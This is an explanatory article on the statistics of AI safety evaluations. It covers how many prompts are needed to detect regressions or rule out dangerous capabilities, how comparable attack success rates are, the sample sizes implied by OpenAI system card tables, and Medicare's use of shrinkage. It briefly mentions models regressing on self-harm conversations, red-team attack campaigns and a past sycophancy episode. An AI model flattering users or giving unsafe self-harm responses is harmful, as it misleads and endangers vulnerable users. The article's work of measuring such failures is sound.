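Suppose a regression raises a model's failure rate tenfold, from 0.01% of prompts in the old version to 0.1% in the new one. A developer who runs both versions on 520 prompts will see no failures from either about 56% of the time. Even when the new version does fail, one or two failures are too few to show a regression. If the old version has none, the new one must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

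How much evidence a clean result provides depends heavily on how common the failure is. If an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 safe responses lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. A single failure would then be stronger evidence, raising the probability to 61%. With the first pair of rates, one failure in 520 would instead lower the probability of the higher rate, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts would be expected to produce about five failures. Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%.

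Small sets are therefore adequate for some purposes. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. It is much easier to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% than to show that the rate has halved or doubled.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, should want a test with no failures to shift those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a failure rate from half that rate to this standard takes 915 prompts at 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Much rarer failures would require more prompts than is practical.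 If the practical limit is 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur does not say that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, is below this limit, because nobody has measured the true rates well. A stricter grader that also counts borderline responses will count more events, which can bring a category's rate above the limit. If that isn't enough, developers need a different kind of evidence.

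One alternative is to search for failures more effectively. An expert who adapts each prompt to the model's last response may find an existing weakness most of the time. In an invented example, Kaur supposes that a campaign of such attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, as much as they would after about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. But a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, not a hundred independent tests, because each prompt depends on the response to the last.

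### Declaring a dangerous capability absent

Developers and governments also use clean results to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sets out the statistical support such a claim would need.

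Evaluators can replace "the model cannot do this" with a claim that a test can support, that the model's true success rate is below a stated threshold. The test assumes that the rate is at or above the threshold, and the evaluator rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes unlikely. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% significance level, 299 trials without a success are enough, close to the rule of three's estimate of 300. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 trials, and if it succeeds twice, 628. The evaluator must choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

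A test can also be too strict to be useful. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of trials is below the 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of recording no successes in 299 trials. If it succeeds even once, the evaluator cannot declare the capability absent, even though that claim would be true. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean result rises to 74%. Evaluators planning such a test therefore need to estimate how far below the threshold the model is likely to be.

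Sequential testing reduces the number of trials. The evaluator checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. The evaluator sets the limits for stopping in advance, and they account for the repeated checking. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two possible success rates explain the results so far.

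Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model with the higher rate and a 20% risk of failing to clear one with the lower. The evaluator can stop and declare the rate low after about 307 trials in a row without a success. Each success adds about 254 trials to that requirement, but a success within roughly the first 80 trials ends the test, and the evaluator declares the rate high. A fixed-length test with the same guarantees always needs 473 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

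Testing for many capabilities requires still more trials. With ten capabilities and a Bonferroni correction, each needs about 530 trials without a success instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that had reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

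The calculation is more complicated when a dangerous task has several steps. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and start an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) from a prepared position before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means if the agent fails every time. In its example, the agent fails all ten trials at each of four milestones, and the question is how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

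If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the claim for at least 169 attempts, counting each attempt at a single milestone separately. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the claim for only 10. Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles a small risk in the first case but multiplies it by about 16 in the second, because the extra attempts help at all four milestones. The figures of 169 and 10 also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared positions, which the test does not check.

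None of these methods is designed to detect a regression. If the threshold is 1%, a developer can correctly clear an old version with a success rate of 0.01% and a new one with a rate of 0.2%, even though the capability has become 20 times as likely to appear. Detecting that change requires comparing the two versions, which takes much larger samples.

### Whether attack success rates are comparable

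More prompts help only if the two rates being compared measure the same thing. Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that produce unsafe behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues used measurement theory to examine the conditions under which such rates can be meaningfully compared between systems. According to Kaur's summary, they concluded that these conditions are rarely met.

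Attack success rates can mislead when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of attacks that seek help with chemical weapons from 54 models. Its score is the chance of a break within one attempt, and in November 2026 it listed 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who compared the ten-attempt figure for GPT-6.2 Astra with the one-attempt figure for Gemini 4 Neon would conclude that the OpenAI model was more than twice as easy to break, when its one-attempt rate was about a quarter of the Google model's. A larger sample would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

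The scoring rule can also bias a comparison between model versions. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a typical refusal phrase. They point out that if a model learned to deflect harmful requests more gently, without such a phrase, it would appear to comply. A developer using this rule could mistake a change in wording for a safety regression.

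The size of the regression in CCDH's comparison also depends on how much credit the grader gives for warnings. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", which means answering as helpfully as possible within safety limits instead of simply refusing. CCDH argued that this was less effective than the old approach, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Quinn adds that GPT-5 often put warnings right next to the risky content, and CCDH considered these warnings a "token gesture". A grader who gave them more credit might have counted fewer than 63 harmful responses from GPT-5, and the gap between the models would have narrowed if GPT-4o's responses contained fewer such warnings. CCDH's judgement may still be the right one for vulnerable teenagers.

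A high attack success rate is not enough to make a test informative either. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but rarely against acceptable ones. If it also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would together provide less evidence of safety than one failed campaign in the original example. To learn how well an attack distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones, evaluators need to try it on a model known to have the weakness and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known weaknesses but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

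The choice of prompts matters too, even when both versions answer the same ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks may be closer than these ordinary queries to what attackers write, but results on them provide little evidence about failure rates in real traffic.

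Prompts can also favour the new version if testers developed them by attacking the old one. Suppose a red team keeps 500 attacks that worked on the old version, and the developer then trains the new version to resist them. The new version will do better on those 500 prompts even if it has become more vulnerable to attacks nobody has tried.

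## OpenAI's safety table for GPT-5.6 in August 2026

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5.6 Sol for its Plus and Pro subscribers. It released a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at the same time. The system card gives a separate score for each harm category, so averaging across categories can't hide a regression. But it doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of prompts in each category, or name the statistical test behind its verdicts. Readers can work out some of this from the scores.

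### The results by category

The table compares Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the version it replaced. Higher scores are safer.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | Comparable |
| Text: nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 | Comparable |
| Text: extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | Comparable |
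| Text: hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | Comparable |
| Text: self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | Comparable |
| Text: gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | Exception |
| Text: sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | Exception |
| Text: sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | Comparable |
| Images: hate | 0.992 | 0.986 | On par |
| Images: extremism | 0.982 | 0.950 | On par |
| Images: self-harm | 0.938 | 0.923 | On par |
| Images: erotic content | 1.000 | 0.986 | On par |
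| Simulated conversations: mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | Largely comparable |
| Simulated conversations: emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | Largely comparable |
| Simulated conversations: self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | Significant regression |

OpenAI uses "on par" and "comparably" to mean no statistically significant difference, so the two exceptions in the text tests are also significant regressions. The failure rate rose from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore and from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content. It tripled from 3.3% to 9.9% in the simulated self-harm conversations, where another model plays a difficult user and adapts to what the tested model writes. In these conversations, OpenAI scores every message from the tested model instead of only the last one.

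For two of the three regressions, OpenAI cites additional protections in the product that it left out of these tests. An extra filter is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and people whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 get further restrictions on sexual content and gore. OpenAI mentions no extra protection against gore for adults. For the third regression, self-harm, it cites online experiments.

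OpenAI describes some results as comparable even though the failure rates rose by a large proportion. The rate for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a bigger relative increase than the one for self-harm. The rate for images related to extremism rose from 1.8% to 5.0%, and the rate in the text test for extremism rose from 5.7% to 9.4%. OpenAI's wording can also make an improvement look like a regression. It says that Luna performs comparably to the June model "with the exception of gore", but Luna's gore score is higher than the June model's, 0.865 against 0.827.

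### Working out the number of prompts

If a category has n prompts and OpenAI marks one response to each as safe or unsafe, the score must be a whole number divided by n. The six models in the text table have only three different extremism scores, and all three are multiples of 1/53:

48/53 = 0.906   49/53 = 0.925   50/53 = 0.943

The smallest number of prompts that can produce all three is 53, and the next is 106. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for an earlier release of Sol and Luna, includes extremism scores of 0.962, 0.981 and 1.000, which are 51, 52 and 53 out of 53. The two cards together contain 13 extremism scores, ten of them below 1.000. If the test had had 106 prompts, about half of those ten should have fallen between the multiples of 1/53, but none did. The test therefore very probably had 53 prompts, although OpenAI has not confirmed this.

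The same reasoning suggests 57 prompts for hate, since 0.965 is 55/57 and 0.982 is 56/57. The evidence is weaker, because every other hate score in August is 1.000, and 113 or 114 prompts would also fit. The older models' hate scores in the July card do not fit 57. OpenAI had just merged its hate and harassment tests, which may explain the mismatch. For sexual content, 268 prompts fit all eleven different scores in the two cards. With 268 prompts, only about a quarter of all three-decimal scores are possible, so eleven matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

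The July gore scores are all possible with a set of 65 prompts, but the August ones are not, so the set has probably changed. The verdict on gore is also evidence about the set's size. If OpenAI treated the two models' results as independent, a drop from 0.827 to 0.765 would be significant at the 5% level only with about 320 prompts or more. A paired comparison could reach significance with about 100 if every prompt whose result changed went from safe to unsafe.

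All of this assumes one yes-or-no grade per prompt and the same prompts for every model. The method can fail if OpenAI averages several responses to a prompt, gives partial credit or leaves some responses ungraded.

### What 53 prompts can detect

On the 53 extremism prompts, the June model failed three times and Sol failed five times. The difference is 3.8 percentage points with a standard error of 5.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points better to 14 points worse for Sol. OpenAI is right that the difference is not significant, but the result is compatible with a failure rate that more than tripled.

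The test's minimum detectable effect is large. Starting from 5.7%, Sol's true failure rate would have to reach about 24% (about 13 failures instead of three) for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If the true rates were the observed ones, the test would have about an 11% chance of detecting the change, and OpenAI would need about 765 prompts per model to raise that to 80%.

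Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so OpenAI could have used a paired comparison. Five changed verdicts, all from safe to unsafe, would give a p-value of 0.06. Six would give 0.03, the first result below the usual 0.05 threshold. If one prompt improved, eight would have to get worse. Even if no prompt improved, the true failure rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

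CCDH's totals allowed a wide range of results from a paired test, but the extremism totals allow only a narrow one. Sol failed on two more prompts than the June model, so the possibilities range from doing worse on two prompts and better on none to doing worse on five and better on three. The p-value is between 0.50 and 0.73 in every case, so the difference would not be statistically significant even if the individual responses were available.

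OpenAI's July card lists perfect extremism scores for three older thinking models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a score of 0.925 for GPT-5.5. A change from no failures to four in 53 prompts has a p-value of about 0.12, so even a drop this large does not cross the threshold.

OpenAI flagged sexual content partly because that test is larger. On 268 prompts, the June model failed 8 times and Sol 23 times, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. With 53 prompts, OpenAI would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding the same deterioration significant. The list of significant regressions therefore depends on the number of prompts in each test as well as on where the model got worse. A larger test might still not have flagged extremism. With 268 prompts and the same two scores, the difference would be 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold.

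### Intervals for small samples

The confidence interval for extremism relies on an approximation that is doubtful at this sample size. According to the central limit theorem, the average of a large sample varies around the true value in a bell-shaped curve, which gives the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should not use this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

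To test this by simulation, they drew 100 true success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each, then counted how often an interval contained the true rate. The standard formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

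The shortfall can be much larger than 2.5 points for safety scores, because failures are rare. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% and a test has 53 prompts. The model will pass all of them about 34% of the time, and the formula will then give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. As a result, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 66% of the time. Three of the six models in the August table have a perfect score on hate, so the formula would give no uncertainty for them. If there were 57 prompts, the rule from the previous section puts the upper limit on each of those models' failure rates at 5.1%.

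Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing a single score with either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval, which uses a formula from 1927, does not shrink to zero width when there are no failures. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. The table compares the standard formula with Wilson's for the extremism test.

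| Model | Failures | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 3 of 53 | −0.6% to 11.9% | 1.9% to 15.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 53 | 1.6% to 17.3% | 4.1% to 20.3% |

The standard interval for the June model includes negative failure rates, which are impossible, and the upper limits of both standard intervals are too low, so they understate how high the failure rates could be. For the difference between the models, an interval built from the Wilson limits runs from 7 points better to 15 points worse, slightly wider than the previous interval.

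The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is worse than the other. With three and five failures in 53, and the two sets of results treated as unrelated, the probability that Sol has the higher failure rate on prompts of this kind is 76%. This figure is more useful for a release decision than "no statistically significant difference", which many readers will take to mean that nothing changed. The method's starting assumption is disputable, since nobody believes that a modern model is as likely to fail on 90% of extremism prompts as on 5%. Bowyer and colleagues defend it because it lets the data determine the result, and they found that the method usually still did at least as well as the standard formula when the true rates were mostly high or mostly low.

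They also object to using a large benchmark's total number of prompts to judge the precision of a sub-task's score. Prompts from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution, so evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately, at its own smaller sample size. The 268 prompts on sexual content therefore don't make the extremism score more precise. Analysts can use a hierarchical model to share information between categories, but this introduces shrinkage.

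### Two checks on "no significant difference"

The August card is OpenAI's first to include separate tests for users under 18, with stricter standards in some areas. The results look quite different from those for adults.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
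| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI mentions gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, then says it observed "no statistically significant differences" from the GPT-5.5 versions. That seems inconsistent with the 17-point rise in eating-disorder scores, which would be significant even with only 50 independent prompts per model. The test probably used more, because an earlier version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637, which requires at least 80 yes-or-no results. With 80 prompts per model, the p-value would be about 0.013.

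OpenAI reports no significant difference between Sol and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on any of the image tests, which is hard to reconcile with an apparent regression on erotic images. The June version scored 1.000 on that test and Sol scored 0.986. The May version scored 0.999, which requires at least 667 yes-or-no results. If the test used about 670 images, the June version had no failures and Sol had about nine. The p-value for that difference would be about 0.004, with or without pairing.

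There are several possible explanations, and the published card does not give enough information to choose between them. OpenAI may have collected several responses to each prompt, or used many similar prompts, which would reduce the effective sample size. It may have corrected for testing many categories at once. The statement about the under-18 results may also be a mistake.

The first two explanations would make the reassuring verdicts even weaker. If OpenAI's procedure did not find a 17-point change in eating disorders significant, it could hardly have found a four-point change in extremism significant. For example, with a Bonferroni correction for the eight text categories, a paired comparison on extremism would be significant only if results worsened on at least nine prompts, rather than six, and improved on none. OpenAI also writes that Luna has a "minor regression" on extremism images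 with "low statistical significance". Luna's failure rate there was 7.0%, almost four times the June model's 1.8%. "Low statistical significance" has no standard meaning, and without a p-value it could describe either a weakly significant result or a non-significant one.

An outside test gives some reason for caution about the under-18 gains as well. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after OpenAI announced a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August. The institute found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that some other protections failed and some had become worse. It tested the whole product, including alerts to parents, and examined a different change from the one on 6 August. Its findings therefore don't contradict OpenAI's table, but they show that protection can get worse in some areas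 even when scores on a fixed set of hard prompts improve.

### Counting the directions

Sol scored lower than the June model on 13 of the 15 tests in the first table, and OpenAI acknowledged three of those declines as significant. Looking at each result separately misses the overall pattern. If Sol were just as safe as the June model, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, at least 13 of 15 would move in the same direction only 0.7% of the time. This calculation, called a sign test, can reveal a widespread decline that is too small to show up in any one category.

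Only one of the six under-18 scores fell. Including them makes the count 14 of 21, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 19% of the time. There are good reasons to keep the tables separate, since OpenAI trains the model to follow different rules for teenagers. But an analyst who decides whether to combine them after seeing the scores can get either answer. The result also depends on the baseline. Against the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol scored lower on nine of the 15 tests, higher on four and the same on two, which is not remarkable. The June version happened to be strong in several areas, and its score of 0.967 on simulated self-harm was far above the 0.852 of the version before it. June is still the right baseline for asking whether users' experience got worse in August, because it is the version they had been using.

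The 0.7% figure also wrongly assumes that the scores are independent. The 15 tests cover only about nine subjects, with three tests on self-harm, three on some form of sexual content, two on extremism and two on hate. All the scores also come from the same two models, so many of them would fall together if a change in training made Sol slightly more likely to comply, or if an automatic grader marked down something in Sol's style. With an average correlation of only 0.2 between the changes, the formula for effective sample size reduces the 15 scores to about four independent ones. Even a fall in all four would be weak evidence of a regression, because four independent scores would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

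Luna scored lower than the June model on ten of the 15 tests, higher on four and the same on one. These results do not independently confirm a regression, because both new models are compared with the same June scores. If the June model scored well partly by luck, both new models would look worse by comparison.

A count also ignores the size of each change, so a drop of 0.3 points in the text test for self-harm counts as much as a drop of 6.6 points in the simulated conversations. An average takes size into account but can hide the declines altogether. The mean of all 21 scores was 0.927 for the June model and 0.928 for Sol, because large gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods for teenagers offset 14 declines, including all three that OpenAI considered significant. OpenAI doesn't publish such a mean, but a developer that did would have reported a very slight improvement.

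The sign test is best used to decide what to investigate next. Thirteen declines out of 15 would justify running larger tests before release in the categories with few prompts. That count does not show which category got worse, or that ChatGPT became less safe overall.

### OpenAI's evidence from online experiments

OpenAI responded to the significant regression in simulated self-harm conversations by saying that online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after the launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

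Both results could be accurate. The simulations use difficult cases and deliberately adversarial users, and a model could do worse on those without doing worse in ordinary conversations. Real users are the people OpenAI is trying to protect, so a large experiment on them deserves more weight than a simulation, if it can detect the relevant change.

Whether an experiment can detect a regression depends on how rare bad responses are. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 0.03% of GPT-5.5's responses broke its mental-health rules. The estimate came from deployment simulation, in which a new model answers past ChatGPT conversations. If the rate for self-harm is similar, an experiment would need about 26,000 graded responses per version to detect a tripling like the one in the offline test. A service with hundreds of millions of users can easily collect that many.

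But the offline regression was in long and difficult conversations. If, hypothetically, such conversations produced 5% of all bad responses, and the number of bad responses in them tripled, the overall rate would rise by only a tenth, from 0.03% to 0.033%. Detecting that increase would take about 5.5 million graded responses per version. Online averages generally have this problem because they include a great many conversations in which nothing could have gone wrong. OpenAI could address it by reporting the online result separately for long conversations about self-harm, with the number of responses and an uncertainty interval.

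After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let proxy measurements block a launch despite good A/B results. The August decision is in tension with that promise, because OpenAI gave more weight to favourable online results than to a statistically significant warning from an offline test. That may have been reasonable, since Sol's 0.901 was still better than the May version's 0.852. But, as with earlier models, OpenAI gave no sample size for the online results.

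### Sample sizes in other system cards

OpenAI has published the size of a small category before. In April 2025, the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini listed a score of 0.93 for o4-mini on extremist propaganda and perfect scores for o3 and the older o1. OpenAI (2025) explained in a footnote that the category had only 30 prompts, of which o4-mini had correctly refused 28.

From that one sentence, a reader can do most of the calculations above. The exact 95% interval for two failures in 30 runs from 0.8% to 22%, and the difference between two failures and none is far from statistically significant. OpenAI was right to warn readers against reading much into the low score. The same warning applies to the perfect scores, which had no footnote, because 30 safe responses out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

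The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is more precise about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of them. For the image tests, it describes the regression on hate only as "not statistically significant". In July, several models had scored 0.999 on hateful images, which again implies at least 667 results. If the test stayed about the same size and the older model failed once, the new model's failure rate would have to be roughly ten times as high for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

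OpenAI has kept this general design. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again has separate sections for challenging prompts, users under 18, images and simulated mental-health conversations. Other developers summarise their results in similar language. Anthropic described four areas of evaluation together, writing that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 on its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity.

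## US hospital death rates: shrinkage that concealed poor performers

Shrinkage is a common remedy for estimates as noisy as those from the 53 extremism prompts. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, used it on its website Hospital Compare, which listed each hospital's death rate after heart attack treatment. Medicare pulled the figures for small hospitals toward the national average, although patients at those hospitals were dying considerably more often than average.

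### Why moving toward the average can help

A baseball player's batting average is the share of his attempts that produce a hit. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more players' abilities, or other such quantities, at once, there is a more accurate method overall than using each one's own average. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that does this. It moves all the averages toward a common point, and moves them further when the noise is large compared with the differences between them. If the noise follows a bell curve of known width, the formula has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are.

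*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season, using each player's first 45 at-bats to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, but the later ones only from .200 to .346, because much of the early spread was luck. Shrinkage kept about a fifth of the distance between each player's early average and the group average of .265, which cut the total squared prediction error by a factor of about 3.5.

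Shrinkage did not improve the estimate for Roberto Clemente, the player who had started best. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and .346 afterwards, while his shrunken estimate was about .290. The raw average was .054 too high, and the shrunken one was too low by about the same amount. Clemente really was better than most of the others, and James and Stein's result guarantees a lower total error, not a lower error for each player.

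### The shrinkage formula

The same method applies to changes in a model's failure rate, and government evaluators use related hierarchical models for AI tests. Let m be the average change across harm categories and τ the standard deviation of the true changes, a measure of how far categories typically lie from that average. One category has an observed change y with a standard error s. Its shrunken estimate is

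estimate = m + w × (y − m)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the raw result, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the average. The best weight makes the expected squared error as small as possible. Across categories, that error is

(1 − w)² × τ² + w² × s²

The first term is the error from pulling categories away from their true values, and the second is the sampling noise that remains. A higher weight reduces the first and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance between them:

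w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight is therefore the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) derives the same weight from a hierarchical model, which treats the groups as draws from a common distribution. It also shows that a noisy group has less influence on the average that the others move toward.

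Suppose failure rates fall by one percentage point on average (m = −1), the spread between categories is 1.5 points, and the self-harm failure rate rises by four points in the test. The result for self-harm then depends on its standard error. The intervals in the table are calculated as if the average and the spread were known.

| Standard error | Weight | Raw estimate and 95% interval | Shrunken estimate and 95% interval |
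|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.20 | +4.0 (−1.9 to +9.9) | 0.0 (−2.6 to +2.6) |
| 1.5 points | 0.50 | +4.0 (+1.1 to +6.9) | +1.5 (−0.6 to +3.6) |
| 1 point | 0.69 | +4.0 (+2.0 to +6.0) | +2.5 (+0.8 to +4.1) |

If failure rates are around 10%, these standard errors correspond to about 200, 800 and 1,800 prompts per model. With 200 prompts, shrinkage turns a measured four-point deterioration into an estimate of no change. With 800, the raw result is statistically significant, but the shrunken interval includes zero. A developer who published only the shrunken figure could report no clear evidence of a regression.

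The spread τ is also an estimate, and ten categories are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if a developer could observe the ten true changes exactly and found a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 1.0 to 2.7. Across that interval, the shrunken estimate in the first row of the table would range from −0.5 to +1.3.

### How Medicare's model treated small hospitals

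About 15% of Medicare's heart-attack patients died within 30 days of admission. Some hospitals treated only a few of these patients a year, so their raw death rates varied widely by chance. Medicare's model predicted each patient's odds of dying from risk factors, such as age and earlier heart attacks, and an effect for the hospital. It treated all the hospital effects as draws from one normal distribution, so it shrank them toward a single average.

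The formula above gives a rough idea of how strong the shrinkage was. Suppose that true death rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A hospital with 23 patients has a standard error of about 7.4 points and a weight of 0.10. If 25% of its patients died, its shrunken rate would be about 16%. A hospital with 467 patients would have a weight of 0.70, and the same raw death rate would shrink to 22%.

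Research had repeatedly found that small hospitals were typically not as good as large ones, which made it unreasonable to shrink their death rates toward the same average. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and Wang, 2010) examined 734,972 heart-attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals, and admissions for heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals that treated more patients had lower death rates for all three conditions, after adjustment for patients' risk factors.

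*The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) examined how Medicare's model handled this pattern, using claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. Silber and colleagues compared the model's results with those of an ordinary regression, which adjusts for patients' risk but does not shrink the hospitals' rates. They concluded that Medicare's model underestimated how poorly low-volume hospitals typically performed, and that it should probably include hospital volume.

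Silber and Rosenbaum later worked with other statisticians to measure the error on new patients. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015), they used 377,615 heart-attack cases from July 2009 to December 2011. They fitted their own version of Medicare's model to the first two years, then checked its predictions against the last six months.

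For this check, they used the fifth of hospitals with the fewest cases. Each of these 747 hospitals had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years, and together they had 1,302 patients in the test period. That averages fewer than two patients per hospital, which is too few to test the model's estimate for any single hospital but enough to check the estimates as a group.

Patients at the small hospitals were older (84 on average, compared with 78 at the largest hospitals) and sicker, so George and colleagues matched each of them with five similar patients from the fifth of hospitals with the most cases. The table shows the deaths in both groups and the rates predicted for the same patients by Medicare's model and by a model that shrinks each hospital's rate toward the average for hospitals of its size.

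| | Smallest hospitals | Similar patients at the largest hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Model with volume-based target | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths among the 1,302 patients at small hospitals, but 369 died. The gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Differences in patients' health that Medicare's records did not capture could explain part of the 8.5-point difference between small and large hospitals, but the model's predictions for small hospitals were too low whatever the cause of the deaths.

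George and colleagues classed a hospital's mortality as high or low only if the 95% interval for its rate lay entirely above or below the national average. Under this rule, Medicare's model rated 4,333 of 4,396 hospitals as average, including all 1,116 in the quarter of hospitals with the fewest patients. Patients therefore could not use these ratings to tell which small hospitals were dangerous.

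### The statisticians' defence and proposals

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, asked for outside advice on such criticisms. The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS) appointed six statisticians, who responded in a white paper. One of them, Sharon-Lise Normand, had co-written both the 2006 paper that proposed the model and the 2010 study by Ross and colleagues.

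Ash, Fienberg and colleagues defended shrinkage itself in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012). If a hospital treated two heart-attack patients, its observed death rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They thought any hospital's true rate was extremely unlikely to fall outside 5% to 25%, so publishing the raw figure would be a mistake. They also argued that greatly reducing the reported differences between hospitals is appropriate when the true differences are small.

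This is a good argument against raw rates, but it doesn't justify pulling a small hospital toward the average of all hospitals. If a hospital has two patients, the best guess about its death rate comes almost entirely from other hospitals, so it matters which ones the model uses. Ash and colleagues therefore made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, and saw a strong case for using its number of beds.

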